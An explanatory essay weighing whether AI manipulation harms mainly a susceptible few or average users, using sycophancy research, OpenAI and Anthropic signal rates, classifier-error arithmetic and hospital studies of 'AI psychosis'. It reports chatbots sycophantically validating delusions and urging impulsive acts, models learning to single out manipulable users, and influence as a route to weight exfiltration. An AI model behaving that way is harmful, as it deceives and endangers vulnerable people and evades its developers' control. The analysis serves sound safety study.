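# AI manipulation at scale: average users or a susceptible few?

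## The claim that a susceptible few matter more than the average user

AI manipulation occurs when an AI system influences people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons to weigh. Research on manipulation has mostly measured how much a conversation with a chatbot influences people on average, and in everyday use that effect looks small. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued for eight weeks against its users' opinions on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everybody. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 21 points.

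Some users have developed delusions or killed themselves after long chatbot conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records such cases, though investigations are still under way, and judges that there is little systematic evidence of widespread AI manipulation.

These facts fit together if chatbots barely affect most people but greatly affect a few. That reading leads to the claim that anyone planning for AI manipulation should focus on the susceptible few rather than the average user. If the claim is right, safety researchers are recruiting the wrong people for many of their trials. But it combines several questions that can have different answers, and whether it is right depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

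### Manipulation, susceptibility and averages

Researchers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as deliberately getting around a person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Both definitions fit a chatbot with a secret sales target, but they fit less well when a chatbot assures a frightened man that his neighbours are watching him, because nobody gave it that objective.

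In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In one cluster, over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, the assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of organised surveillance while the users' suspicions grew more elaborate. A definition of manipulation that required intent would exclude many of the cases that make people worry about a susceptible few. The definition at the start of this section doesn't require intent, but it makes manipulation harder to distinguish from ordinary flattery and error, which can turn into it by degrees.

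Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, even when it fails, because it bypasses the person's judgement. It causes outcome harm only if it changes the person's beliefs or actions for the worse. The claim about a susceptible few concerns outcome harm. For example, a thousand people could read the same manipulative reply and only one of them act on it.

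Susceptibility is how much a given influence changes a given person. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, Anna Gausen points out that it varies with the length of the interaction and the setting as well as with the user. So the susceptible minority, the small share of users whom an influence changes far more than it changes others, need not be a fixed type of person. Someone might join it after a bereavement or a week without sleep and leave it a month later.

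The average effect of an influence is the total change it produces divided by the number of people exposed. The tail effect is the change in the few people most affected. One can be small while the other is large. An average of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everybody moved by 0.034, or that one person in twenty moved by 0.68 and the other nineteen stayed where they were. (The second pattern is invented, to show the arithmetic.)

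A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause harm, by what steps, to whom and how badly. One might start with a company rewriting its chatbot's instructions to shift public opinion on a tax, and the average effect is the right thing to measure in that case. The average is close to useless for a threat model that starts with a chatbot agreeing with a user's delusion until the user acts on it.

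### Why assistants tend to agree with their users

Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it towards responses that score well. Part of the score comes from human approval, either directly or through a second model that predicts that approval. People often approve of answers that agree with them or flatter them, so training can push a model towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

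*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the best-known example, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update's training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. The updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users had liked it in small-scale tests. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

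Approval is only part of the cause, though. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence linking sycophancy to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of approval training, as mostly observational. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of fairly small open models, taken from successive stages of training. Every base model, trained only to predict text, already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt. The habit of dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every version that had gone through later training. Approval alone does not explain this second habit either, because later training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences.

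A sycophantic model can harm susceptible users without singling them out. It may tell an accountant that her spreadsheet is excellent and tell a man who is becoming paranoid that his evidence is excellent. The model's tendency is the same in both conversations, and most of the difference in harm comes from the person and the situation.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that a susceptible few matter more can mean three things. The concentration claim is that present harm falls mostly on a few susceptible users. The targeting claim is that a deliberate manipulator, whether a person or a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend), would do best by reaching these users. The design claim is that developers and researchers should build their threat models and safety tests around these users.

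The concentration claim has the most direct evidence. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe kind, in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The overall potential for distortion rose with signs that the user was vulnerable. That association is only suggestive, because the same AI model graded both vulnerability and the potential for distortion from the same transcripts, which may account for some of the link.

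*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a small trial, is some evidence against this claim. It divided its chatbot users into 31 vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people, based on mental health conditions, social health, loneliness, self-esteem and neuroticism. Over three weeks, the vulnerable group reported no greater effect on their social lives than the less vulnerable group. A sample of 78 people is far too small to reveal rare, severe harm, but the result is a reason not to assume that the obvious markers of vulnerability identify the people a chatbot will change most.

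The argument that a susceptible few matter more is mainly about incentives. A fraudster who needs ten victims does not care how well the average person resists, and an AI system can talk to everybody at little cost and drop those who do not respond. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to single out the manipulable ones even when they made up only 2% of the total. Gausen adds that influencing one person could be a step toward a larger danger, such as a model getting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's control.

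A manipulator's incentives depend on the goal, however. A company or government that wants to win a referendum needs to shift many people's views slightly, while a manipulator who wants access to something restricted needs a susceptible person who has that access. Suppose that 1,000 people have it and that 0.1% of people are susceptible. If the two traits are unrelated, the manipulator can expect to find one suitable person among the thousand, and has to work out who it is. That person may also be very hard to direct, even if they are easy to influence, for example if they are in the middle of a psychotic episode.

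A gap in current testing gives the design claim some support. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 participants through crowd-working platforms and left studying the exploitation of vulnerable populations to future work. One experiment could hardly have covered both, since researchers cannot ethically induce serious harm to measure it. But Akbulut and colleagues also argue that mild effects on ordinary people are worth studying, because low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society.

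The concentration claim can hold without the other two. Harm could fall mostly on a few people because they happen to use a sycophantic model at a bad moment, even if they would be of little use to anyone trying to manipulate people deliberately. And even if nearly all the harm falls on a few, the best remedy might be to make the model less sycophantic towards everybody, which a developer can test on ordinary conversations without identifying the few. The design claim could be right even if the concentration claim is wrong today, provided that deliberate targeting becomes the larger danger in future.

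### Expected harm

For the concentration claim, the comparison between the few and the many comes down to a formula:

Expected harm = number of users × the sum over groups of (group's share of users × rise in probability of a harmful act × severity of the act)

The rise in probability is the change that the chatbot causes over a fixed period, such as a year, compared with what the same people would have done without it. It can be negative for a group that chatbots help.

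The table splits 800 million users into a susceptible 0.1% and everybody else, and treats all harmful acts as equally severe. The 800 million is the weekly figure for ChatGPT that OpenAI's chief executive had given by October 2025, according to Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. Every other input is an assumption chosen for illustration.

| Group | People | Rise in probability | Extra harmful acts |
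|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible 0.1% | 800,000 | 1 percentage point | 8,000 |
| Everybody else, lower assumption | 799.2 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 800 |
| Everybody else, higher assumption | 799.2 million | 1 in 50,000 | about 16,000 |

If ordinary users' risk is the lower of the two assumed values, the susceptible minority accounts for ten times as many acts as all other users together. If it is the higher value, the minority accounts for half as many, and the average user is the larger problem, even though the minority itself is unchanged. Epidemiologists call this second pattern the prevention paradox, in which many people at low risk produce more cases than a few at high risk. Both assumed values are tiny, and few people would have a firm intuition about which is closer to the truth.

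Whether the susceptible few matter more is an empirical question about ratios. There are 999 ordinary users for each susceptible one, so the susceptible group adds more to the total risk only if its members' rise in risk is more than 999 times everybody else's. Their rise is 10,000 times as large under the lower assumption and 500 times as large under the higher one. If 1% of users were susceptible, any ratio above 99 would be enough.

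The number of users doesn't affect this comparison. OpenAI's Adam Fry has since put ChatGPT's active users at 1.2 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). That raises every figure in the last column by half but doesn't change the ranking. A large number of users is a good reason to take rare harms seriously, but it multiplies small effects on ordinary users just as much, so it is not evidence that the few matter more.

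Susceptible users could still account for more of the total harm if their acts were more severe. If each were three times as harmful as an act by anyone else, their 8,000 acts would do as much harm as 24,000 acts by other users, more than the actual 16,000. Counting acts also misses some harms. A one-point shift in a close election, for example, may decide the result even though no single voter did anything harmful.

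The number of people who came to harm also doesn't settle whether the danger lies with a susceptible few, because any rare harm affects few people. On the higher assumption, about 24,000 of 800 million users (0.003%) commit a harmful act because of the chatbot, yet two thirds of them come from the ordinary population. The concentration claim is true only if the people who came to harm were at much higher risk beforehand. If "susceptible" just means "came to harm", the claim is true by definition.

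Judging the claim therefore requires estimating the susceptible share of users, how much risk rises within that share and among everyone else, and how severe the resulting acts are in each group. The total harm then depends on the number of users. Developers' reports offer only a rough starting point for estimating the susceptible share. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but showing signs of illness is not the same as being susceptible to a chatbot's influence, and the company warns of false positives in detecting anything so rare.

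The two rises in risk are even harder to estimate. If all 10,101 people in the study by Akbulut and colleagues had used a chatbot, then under the higher assumption the ordinary users would have committed about 0.2 extra harmful acts in total. The roughly ten people in a susceptible 0.1% minority would have added 0.1 of an act. A trial of that size could not distinguish the two assumptions by counting acts, even if it were ethical to run. Researchers have to estimate both numbers indirectly, from records of real cases, comparisons with human manipulators, or changes in opinion that may not lead to action.

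## Turning reported rates into numbers of people

A signal rate is the share of users, messages or conversations that a developer's classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags as showing possible signs of a problem. Signal rates come from real use rather than experiments. Multiplying one by the number of users usually gives a large number of people, but that number can be several times too high or too low, depending on how often the classifier errs and whether the same people show signs every week.

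### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how common three kinds of signs were among ChatGPT's users in a given week. One kind was possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a period of abnormally high mood and energy). The table converts the rates into numbers of people, using both the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had that month and the latest count of 1.2 billion.

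| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People at 800 million | People at 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (broader definition) | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

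The last column assumes the rates have not changed since October 2025. That is a big assumption, because ChatGPT has gained 400 million users since then and OpenAI has replaced its default model. OpenAI warned at the time that the estimates might change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed.

OpenAI does not seem to have published newer figures. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls the cases uncommon but gives no figure. In October 2026 the company released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' coverage, says teenage users averaged under 15 minutes a day and under 2% had sessions of more than three hours, but it gives no rate of distress.

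There is also little earlier data to compare the rates with. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that OpenAI's investigators at one stage looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material but not for signs of distress. So nobody outside the company can tell from these figures whether the problem is growing.

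The rows of the table can't be added up either, because some users show more than one kind of sign. The share of users showing at least one sign is between 0.15%, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all. Out of 800 million users, that is between 1.2 million and almost 3 million people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that "millions" of people a week sent messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Those two groups total 2.4 million people if nobody is in both, but fewer than 2 million if more than a third of each group is also in the other.

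Futurism's *By the Numbers* reported that 2.4 million people were confiding suicidal thoughts. That is twice 0.15% of 800 million, which is 1.2 million, perhaps because someone added the attachment group to the suicide group.

The number of users is uncertain too. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. ChatGPT's count treats each login as a user and identifies logged-out visitors by their browser cookies. Someone with a work account and a private account counts twice, and someone who clears their cookies may too. If a tenth (an invented figure) of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, and people with signs of psychosis or mania had duplicates as often as everyone else, the 840,000 would fall to 756,000, a small error compared with the others in this calculation.

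### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

The most detailed figures from another developer come from Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues sampled their 1.5 million conversations at random from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest.

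Opus graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three covered the potential to distort beliefs, values and actions, and the other four measured conditions that might make distortion more likely: vulnerability, attachment to the assistant, dependence on it and treating it as an authority. If a conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, which the researchers call "actualized" distortion. Examples include a user acting on a false belief or regretting having sent a message Claude wrote.

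| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample | Number per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability | about 1 in 300 | 5,000 | about 300,000 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 1,140 | 76,000 |
| Actualized distortion of beliefs about reality | 0.048% | 720 | 48,000 |
| Actualized distortion of actions | 0.018% | 270 | 18,000 |

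Sharma and colleagues calculated the 300,000 and the 76,000 themselves, as daily totals for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. They chose 100 million as a conservative number for a service of ChatGPT's size. The other two figures in the last column come from applying the same arithmetic to the actualized rates.

The extrapolation assumes that people use the larger chatbot as they use Claude. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind. The share was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for healthcare and wellness and for society and culture. If the software conversations contributed nothing to the 0.076%, a chatbot with the same mix of other topics but no software would have a rate of about 0.13%. A chatbot that people used mainly to discuss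 their relationships might have an even higher rate.

The grading is also less precise than the figures suggest. When the researchers compared Opus with human raters, over 95% of its grades were within one level of the human grade. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A grader that always answered "mild" would pass it on any set of conversations in which fewer than 5% were severe, yet it would never find a severe case. Opus surely does much better than that, but the 0.076% depends on how accurately it separates severe cases from moderate ones, and agreement within one level is little evidence of that accuracy.

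Haiku's screening also missed some cases. It kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any scale. If it missed severe cases at the same rate as the rest, the 0.076% rate would rise to about 0.084%.

In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe potential for distortion seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. But people who submit feedback are not a random sample, and the researchers say one possible explanation is a change in who submits it.

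### Why potential is not harm

Sharma and colleagues use a doctor and a patient to explain what they mean by potential. The doctor controls which medicines the patient can get and shapes what the patient believes about their health, so every consultation has some potential to disempower the patient. Most consultations don't disempower the patient, because the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

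For beliefs about reality, the severity grade depends mainly on what the assistant wrote rather than on how the user responded. A conversation counts as severe if the assistant confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information. The 0.076% could therefore include both a student who discovers within a minute that a source the assistant provided doesn't exist and a man who spends the night barricading his door after the assistant confirms his delusion.

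The actualized rates come closer to measuring harm. Opus looked for actualized distortion in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so dividing the 0.048% actualized rate by the 0.076% rate of severe potential doesn't give the proportion of severe cases that ended badly. The researchers regard the actualized rates as probable lower bounds, since someone who acts on bad advice may never return to tell the chatbot about it. But Opus can also mistake a joke or a story for a real event, which would push the rates up. The published 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052% accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in grading.

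### Users, messages and conversations

OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% are similar only by coincidence, because they measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the share of users whom its classifier flagged for signs of illness. Anthropic's is the share of conversations graded severe, a grade that mostly reflects how the assistant behaved.

To estimate how many people are affected, we need to know how many of the relevant conversations each person has. At 76,000 a day, a chatbot would have 532,000 conversations a week with severe potential to distort beliefs. Those could involve 532,000 people who each had one that week, or 76,000 people who each had one every day.

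The share of users affected can be much higher than the share of conversations. If everybody had ten conversations a week and no user had more than one of the 0.076% of conversations affected, 0.76% of users would have one in a given week. With the same number of conversations per user, if a small group had only affected conversations and nobody else had any, the share would be 0.076% of users. The concentration claim from the previous section is partly about which of these patterns is closer to the truth, and a rate per conversation cannot distinguish them.

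OpenAI published rates for both users and messages, which gives a rough estimate of how many flagged messages each flagged user sends. For psychosis and mania, 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages were flagged. The average flagged user therefore sends a seventh as many flagged messages as the average user sends messages of any kind. ChatGPT's users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to statistics compiled by the software vendor Panto. There were somewhat over 700 million users, so the average was about 25 messages each, which implies three or four flagged messages a week per flagged user.

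This is an average, though, so it doesn't show how the messages are distributed. Most of these people might have one bad evening and send four alarming messages. It's also possible that nine in ten send a single ambiguous message and the rest send about 25 each, in which case the people of most concern would be only a tenth of the group but in much more trouble.

The same check doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI defined its rates for users and messages differently. Its rate for users covers explicit indicators of potential planning or intent. Its rate for messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

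### False positives and missed cases

A classifier misses some real cases and flags some people who are not cases. Its sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real cases that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of people who are not cases that it flags. Its precision is the share of people it flags who are real cases.

OpenAI acknowledges it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 would have the disease. A test that was right 99% of the time would find 99 of them but also flag 9,999 healthy people, so only about one positive result in a hundred would be real.

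The following equation shows how both errors affect a signal rate:

Flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving it for the true share gives:

True share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose that OpenAI's classifier for psychosis and mania has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, meaning it wrongly flags one unaffected user in 2,000. Both numbers are assumptions. If the classifier flags 0.07% of users, the share who are actually affected is (0.07% − 0.05%) / (80% − 0.05%), or about 0.025%. At 800 million users, that is 200,000 people instead of 560,000. The classifier would find 160,000 of them, miss 40,000, and wrongly flag 400,000 others.

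Missed cases push the other way, as the table shows. All of its error rates are assumed.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True share | People at 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.05% | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| 40% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 400,000 |
| 80% | 0.01% | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 40% | 0.01% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The published rate of 0.07% could mean 200,000 people or 1.2 million. OpenAI has not published this classifier's false-positive or false-negative rate, or said whether the 0.07% is already corrected for these errors. If it is, it shouldn't be corrected again. If it isn't, the false-positive rate can't be above 0.07%, because false positives alone would then exceed the reported total. Even with a false-positive rate below that limit, the classifier could be right about more than 99.9% of unaffected users and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

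A classifier might flag some people by mistake, such as a novelist who writes a monologue for a paranoid character or a woman who pastes in her brother's messages to ask whether he needs help. Transluce tested 77 versions of AI models on simulated users in crisis and found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggle with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. The test measured models' responses, so it doesn't show how many real users are in crisis, but a classifier may well have trouble with the same material.

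Missed cases are harder to picture because nobody has a list of them. OpenAI notes that warning signs can be subtle or spread over separate conversations that may each look harmless alone. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time would miss some of the people who show these signs.

A test of a different system also suggests that some cases are missed. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert reached the parent. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that most of the tests may have ended before the parental controls became active, which can take hours. The testers answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. However, the parental alerts are not the system behind the 0.07%, and a company might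 set a much higher threshold for contacting a parent than for counting a user.

### From a week to a year

OpenAI's rates cover a single week, but a year is a more natural period for estimating expected harm because acts such as suicide attempts are rare. Converting a weekly rate into a yearly one requires knowing how long people show signs and whether the signs return.

If the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, then 0.07% of users show them over a year, just as in a single week. If every episode lasts four weeks and nobody has a second one, a new group of people replaces the old one 13 times in 52 weeks. The yearly share is then 13 × 0.07%, or about 0.9%. With 800 million users, that is the difference between 560,000 people and 7.3 million. (Both figures assume that the same 800 million people use ChatGPT all year.)

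If half the people flagged in any week show signs all year and the other half are in a four-week episode that never recurs, the yearly share falls in between, at about 0.5%, or 3.9 million people. The share could also be higher than 0.9%, because someone who is ill for months may mention it to ChatGPT in only one week. If that were true of everyone flagged, the yearly share would be 3.6%.

If the same people show signs all year, the susceptible minority is a small group with lasting problems, whom a developer could in principle learn to recognise. High turnover would instead mean a much larger group of people who are well most of the time, and a list of vulnerable users would be out of date within a month. It would also fit the idea that susceptibility is often temporary.

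False positives may also build up faster than real cases. Take the earlier example, with a true share of 0.025% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. If the classifier wrongly flagged different people each week, it would wrongly flag about 2.6% of users during the year. Real episodes, if they lasted four weeks each, would affect about 0.3%. Roughly nine in ten of the people flagged during the year would therefore be false positives, compared with about seven in ten in a single week. The build-up would be slower if the classifier kept wrongly flagging the same people, such as the novelist, who may be working on that character for a year.

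### Signs of distress and signs of influence

OpenAI's rates would count people who show signs of distress or attachment, whether or not the AI influenced them, even if its classifiers were perfect. A man with schizophrenia who tells ChatGPT about the voices he hears belongs in the 0.07% even if the replies are sensible and don't change what he believes or does. Some of the 560,000 would have shown the same signs without a chatbot, since psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots did. Futurism nevertheless treats the rates as a measure of crises that occur "after users have their delusional beliefs consistently validated by a sycophantic chatbot", but OpenAI's estimate does not show that a chatbot validated these users' delusions.

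The rates can also miss people whom a chatbot influences. Someone might leave a good job or lend money to a swindler because a chatbot praised the idea, yet show no signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or attachment to the chatbot. The share of users who show signs of distress could therefore be higher or lower than the share who are susceptible.

Emotional attachment is a little closer to influence, because the person is attached to the chatbot itself. But people can be very fond of a chatbot that has not changed their opinions, and lonely users may have turned to it because they were already lonely.

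Anthropic's 0.048% for actualized distortion of beliefs comes closest, since it counts only conversations with some sign that the user adopted the false belief. Yet Sharma and colleagues found that assistants most commonly distorted beliefs by sycophantically agreeing with what users already thought, and that users often sought out the distortions and built on them. In many of these conversations, the user probably arrived with at least part of the belief. The transcripts show that the assistant agreed and the user acted, but not whether the user would have acted anyway.

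## Estimating how many cases chatbots cause

Psychosis and suicidal thinking are common enough that a product with 800 million users would have many users with each, even if it caused no cases of either. Sceptics argue that news stories and the rate at which users show signs of these problems are weak evidence that chatbots cause "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Answering them requires estimating excess cases, meaning those that would not have happened without the chatbot. That estimate requires a base rate, which is how common the condition would be among the same people if they didn't use chatbots.

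### How many cases to expect without chatbots

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of working-age adults and found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. Suicidal thoughts are far more common. The US government's mental health agency, SAMHSA (2026), estimates that 5.3% of American adults seriously considered suicide in 2025, 1.8% made a plan and 0.9%, or 2.3 million people, attempted it. Older World Health Organization surveys, summarised in *Suicidal ideation and behavior in youth in low- and middle-income countries*, found lower rates of about 2% a year for suicidal thoughts and 0.3% to 0.4% for attempts.

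Base rates like these could produce OpenAI's signal rates even if ChatGPT caused no cases. If 1.8% of 800 million users made a suicide plan each year, that would be 14.4 million people. If each of them spent four weeks planning, about 1.1 million would be doing so in any given week, close to the 1.2 million that OpenAI's rate implies. If 0.4% of users live with a psychotic illness, that would be 3.2 million people, nearly six times the 560,000 flagged for possible psychosis or mania. The four weeks and the 0.4% are assumptions, and many people would never mention their illness or their plans to a chatbot.

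News stories have the same weakness. If one in ten of the 2.3 million Americans who attempted suicide had discussed it with a chatbot beforehand (again an assumption), 230,000 attempts would have a distressing chat log, even if chatbots had made no difference.

The sceptics' argument shows that the numbers are compatible with no effect. They are also compatible with a substantial one, as a simple formula makes clear:

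Excess cases = number of users × base rate × (relative risk − 1)

The relative risk is the users' risk divided by what it would have been without the chatbot. At a rounded base rate of 25 per 100,000, 800 million users would have 200,000 new cases of psychosis a year without AI. A relative risk of 1.05 would add 10,000. The causal share, meaning the proportion of all cases that chatbots caused, would be 10,000 out of 210,000, or just under 5%. The other users who became psychotic would have done so anyway, and their chat logs might look much like those from the cases chatbots caused.

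Ten thousand extra cases of psychosis a year would be a serious harm, but they would be hard to see in the total because nobody counts all the new cases among 800 million people. The 95% confidence interval that Jongsma and colleagues give for their average rate, 22.0 to 31.7, corresponds to 176,000 to 254,000 cases a year in a population that size. Their rates also varied greatly between places and with the method of finding cases. Chance is a smaller obstacle, because it would change a count of 200,000 by only about 450 from year to year. But chance does matter in a single region with good records. A health service for 1.4 million people would expect 350 new cases a year, and a 5% rise would add 17 or 18, about the size of the usual chance variation.

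National trends can at least rule out a very large effect. WBHM's *Teen suicide is on the decline, new federal data shows* reports that US adults' rates of suicidal thoughts and attempts stayed about the same between 2021 and 2024. SAMHSA (2025) reports that the share of adolescents who had seriously considered suicide in the past year fell from 12.9% to 10.1% over the same period. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so if chatbots were making suicidal thoughts much more common, something else must have been offsetting the increase. But a small effect could easily go undetected in these figures. A 5% relative rise would take the adult rate of suicidal thoughts from 5% to 5.25%, and random sampling error could produce a change of about that size between two annual surveys of 70,000 people.

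The number of excess cases is also a net figure. If chatbots triggered 15,000 cases and prevented 5,000, the excess would be 10,000, even though 15,000 people would have been harmed.

### Hospital records

Even when a psychiatrist knows that a patient used a chatbot heavily, the psychiatrist often can't tell what effect it had. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González reports three possibilities described by Karthik Sarma of the University of California, San Francisco. Heavy use might be a symptom, like the many showers one of Sarma's patients takes when becoming manic. It might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it might hasten or worsen an illness that was coming anyway. A count of excess cases includes people whom a chatbot made ill, but it mostly misses those whose illness was hastened or worsened, since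 someone who becomes psychotic in March instead of June doesn't change the year's total.

The largest study to sort cases in roughly this way is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, October 2026). The researchers searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for notes from December 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned AI, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. After they read the notes, 73 patients remained. For 28 of them, the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in harmless ways, such as looking up recipes.

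Among the 28 patients with worsened psychosis, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 and precipitated new ones in 3. In 6 others it had become the object of the delusion, and one case fitted no category. If chatbots caused only the 3 cases with new symptoms outright, that is 11% of the group, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 28%. The classification also depends on what clinicians happened to write down, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated their rating system.

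Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. That's plausible, but the difference could also arise because people in a first episode tend to be young and may use chatbots more, or because clinicians may ask more questions when they first meet a patient. A first episode also doesn't mean that the person was previously well. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 24 had received outpatient treatment.

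The paper describes its headline rate of 0.013% in two ways. The results section presents it as a share of everyone receiving mental health care, which matches the arithmetic (28 divided by 215,712). The discussion presents it as the rate among patients diagnosed with psychosis, but that rate would be much higher. If those patients were 5% of the total (an assumed figure), it would be 0.26%.

Bergson and colleagues also write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. But their figure counts patients at one hospital system who, according to notes spanning more than three years, were made worse by a chatbot. OpenAI's figures are signal rates for a single week, whatever the cause. Because these figures measure different things, they could be close even if one were wrong by a factor of ten.

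The timing of the cases is slightly more informative. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind the sycophancy episode of 2025, in May 2024, and clinicians documented 24 of the 28 interactions after that. The months after the release make up a little over half of the study period, so an even spread would have put about 16 interactions in them. However, chatbot use was growing quickly and clinicians were hearing more about AI psychosis, which could also explain some of the increase.

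In an earlier Danish study that used a similar method, researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The preprint, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, reports 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. The most common harm was worsened or consolidated delusions, which affected 11 patients, or 0.02% of all those in the study, not far from the Vanderbilt rate. The rest had problems such as suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that looked constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

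Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, believes there are many more cases than the 38 found. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he also attributes part of the rise in such notes to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. Both points make sense, since clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and could record only what they knew. But finding more cases would not show how many of these patients would have deteriorated anyway. Østergaard's team stresses that the study does not establish causation, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, reaches the same conclusion about the evidence as a whole.

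### A survey of friends and relatives

Hospital records miss people who never see a psychiatrist. In 2025 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to include them by surveying his readers about people they knew (*In Search Of AI Psychosis*, Astral Codex Ten). He didn't reveal the subject in advance, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to take part. He asked whether respondents or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant family, co-workers and the respondent's 100 closest friends.

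The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each had 150 such people, or 623,400 in total, which gives one case per 8,000. Because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

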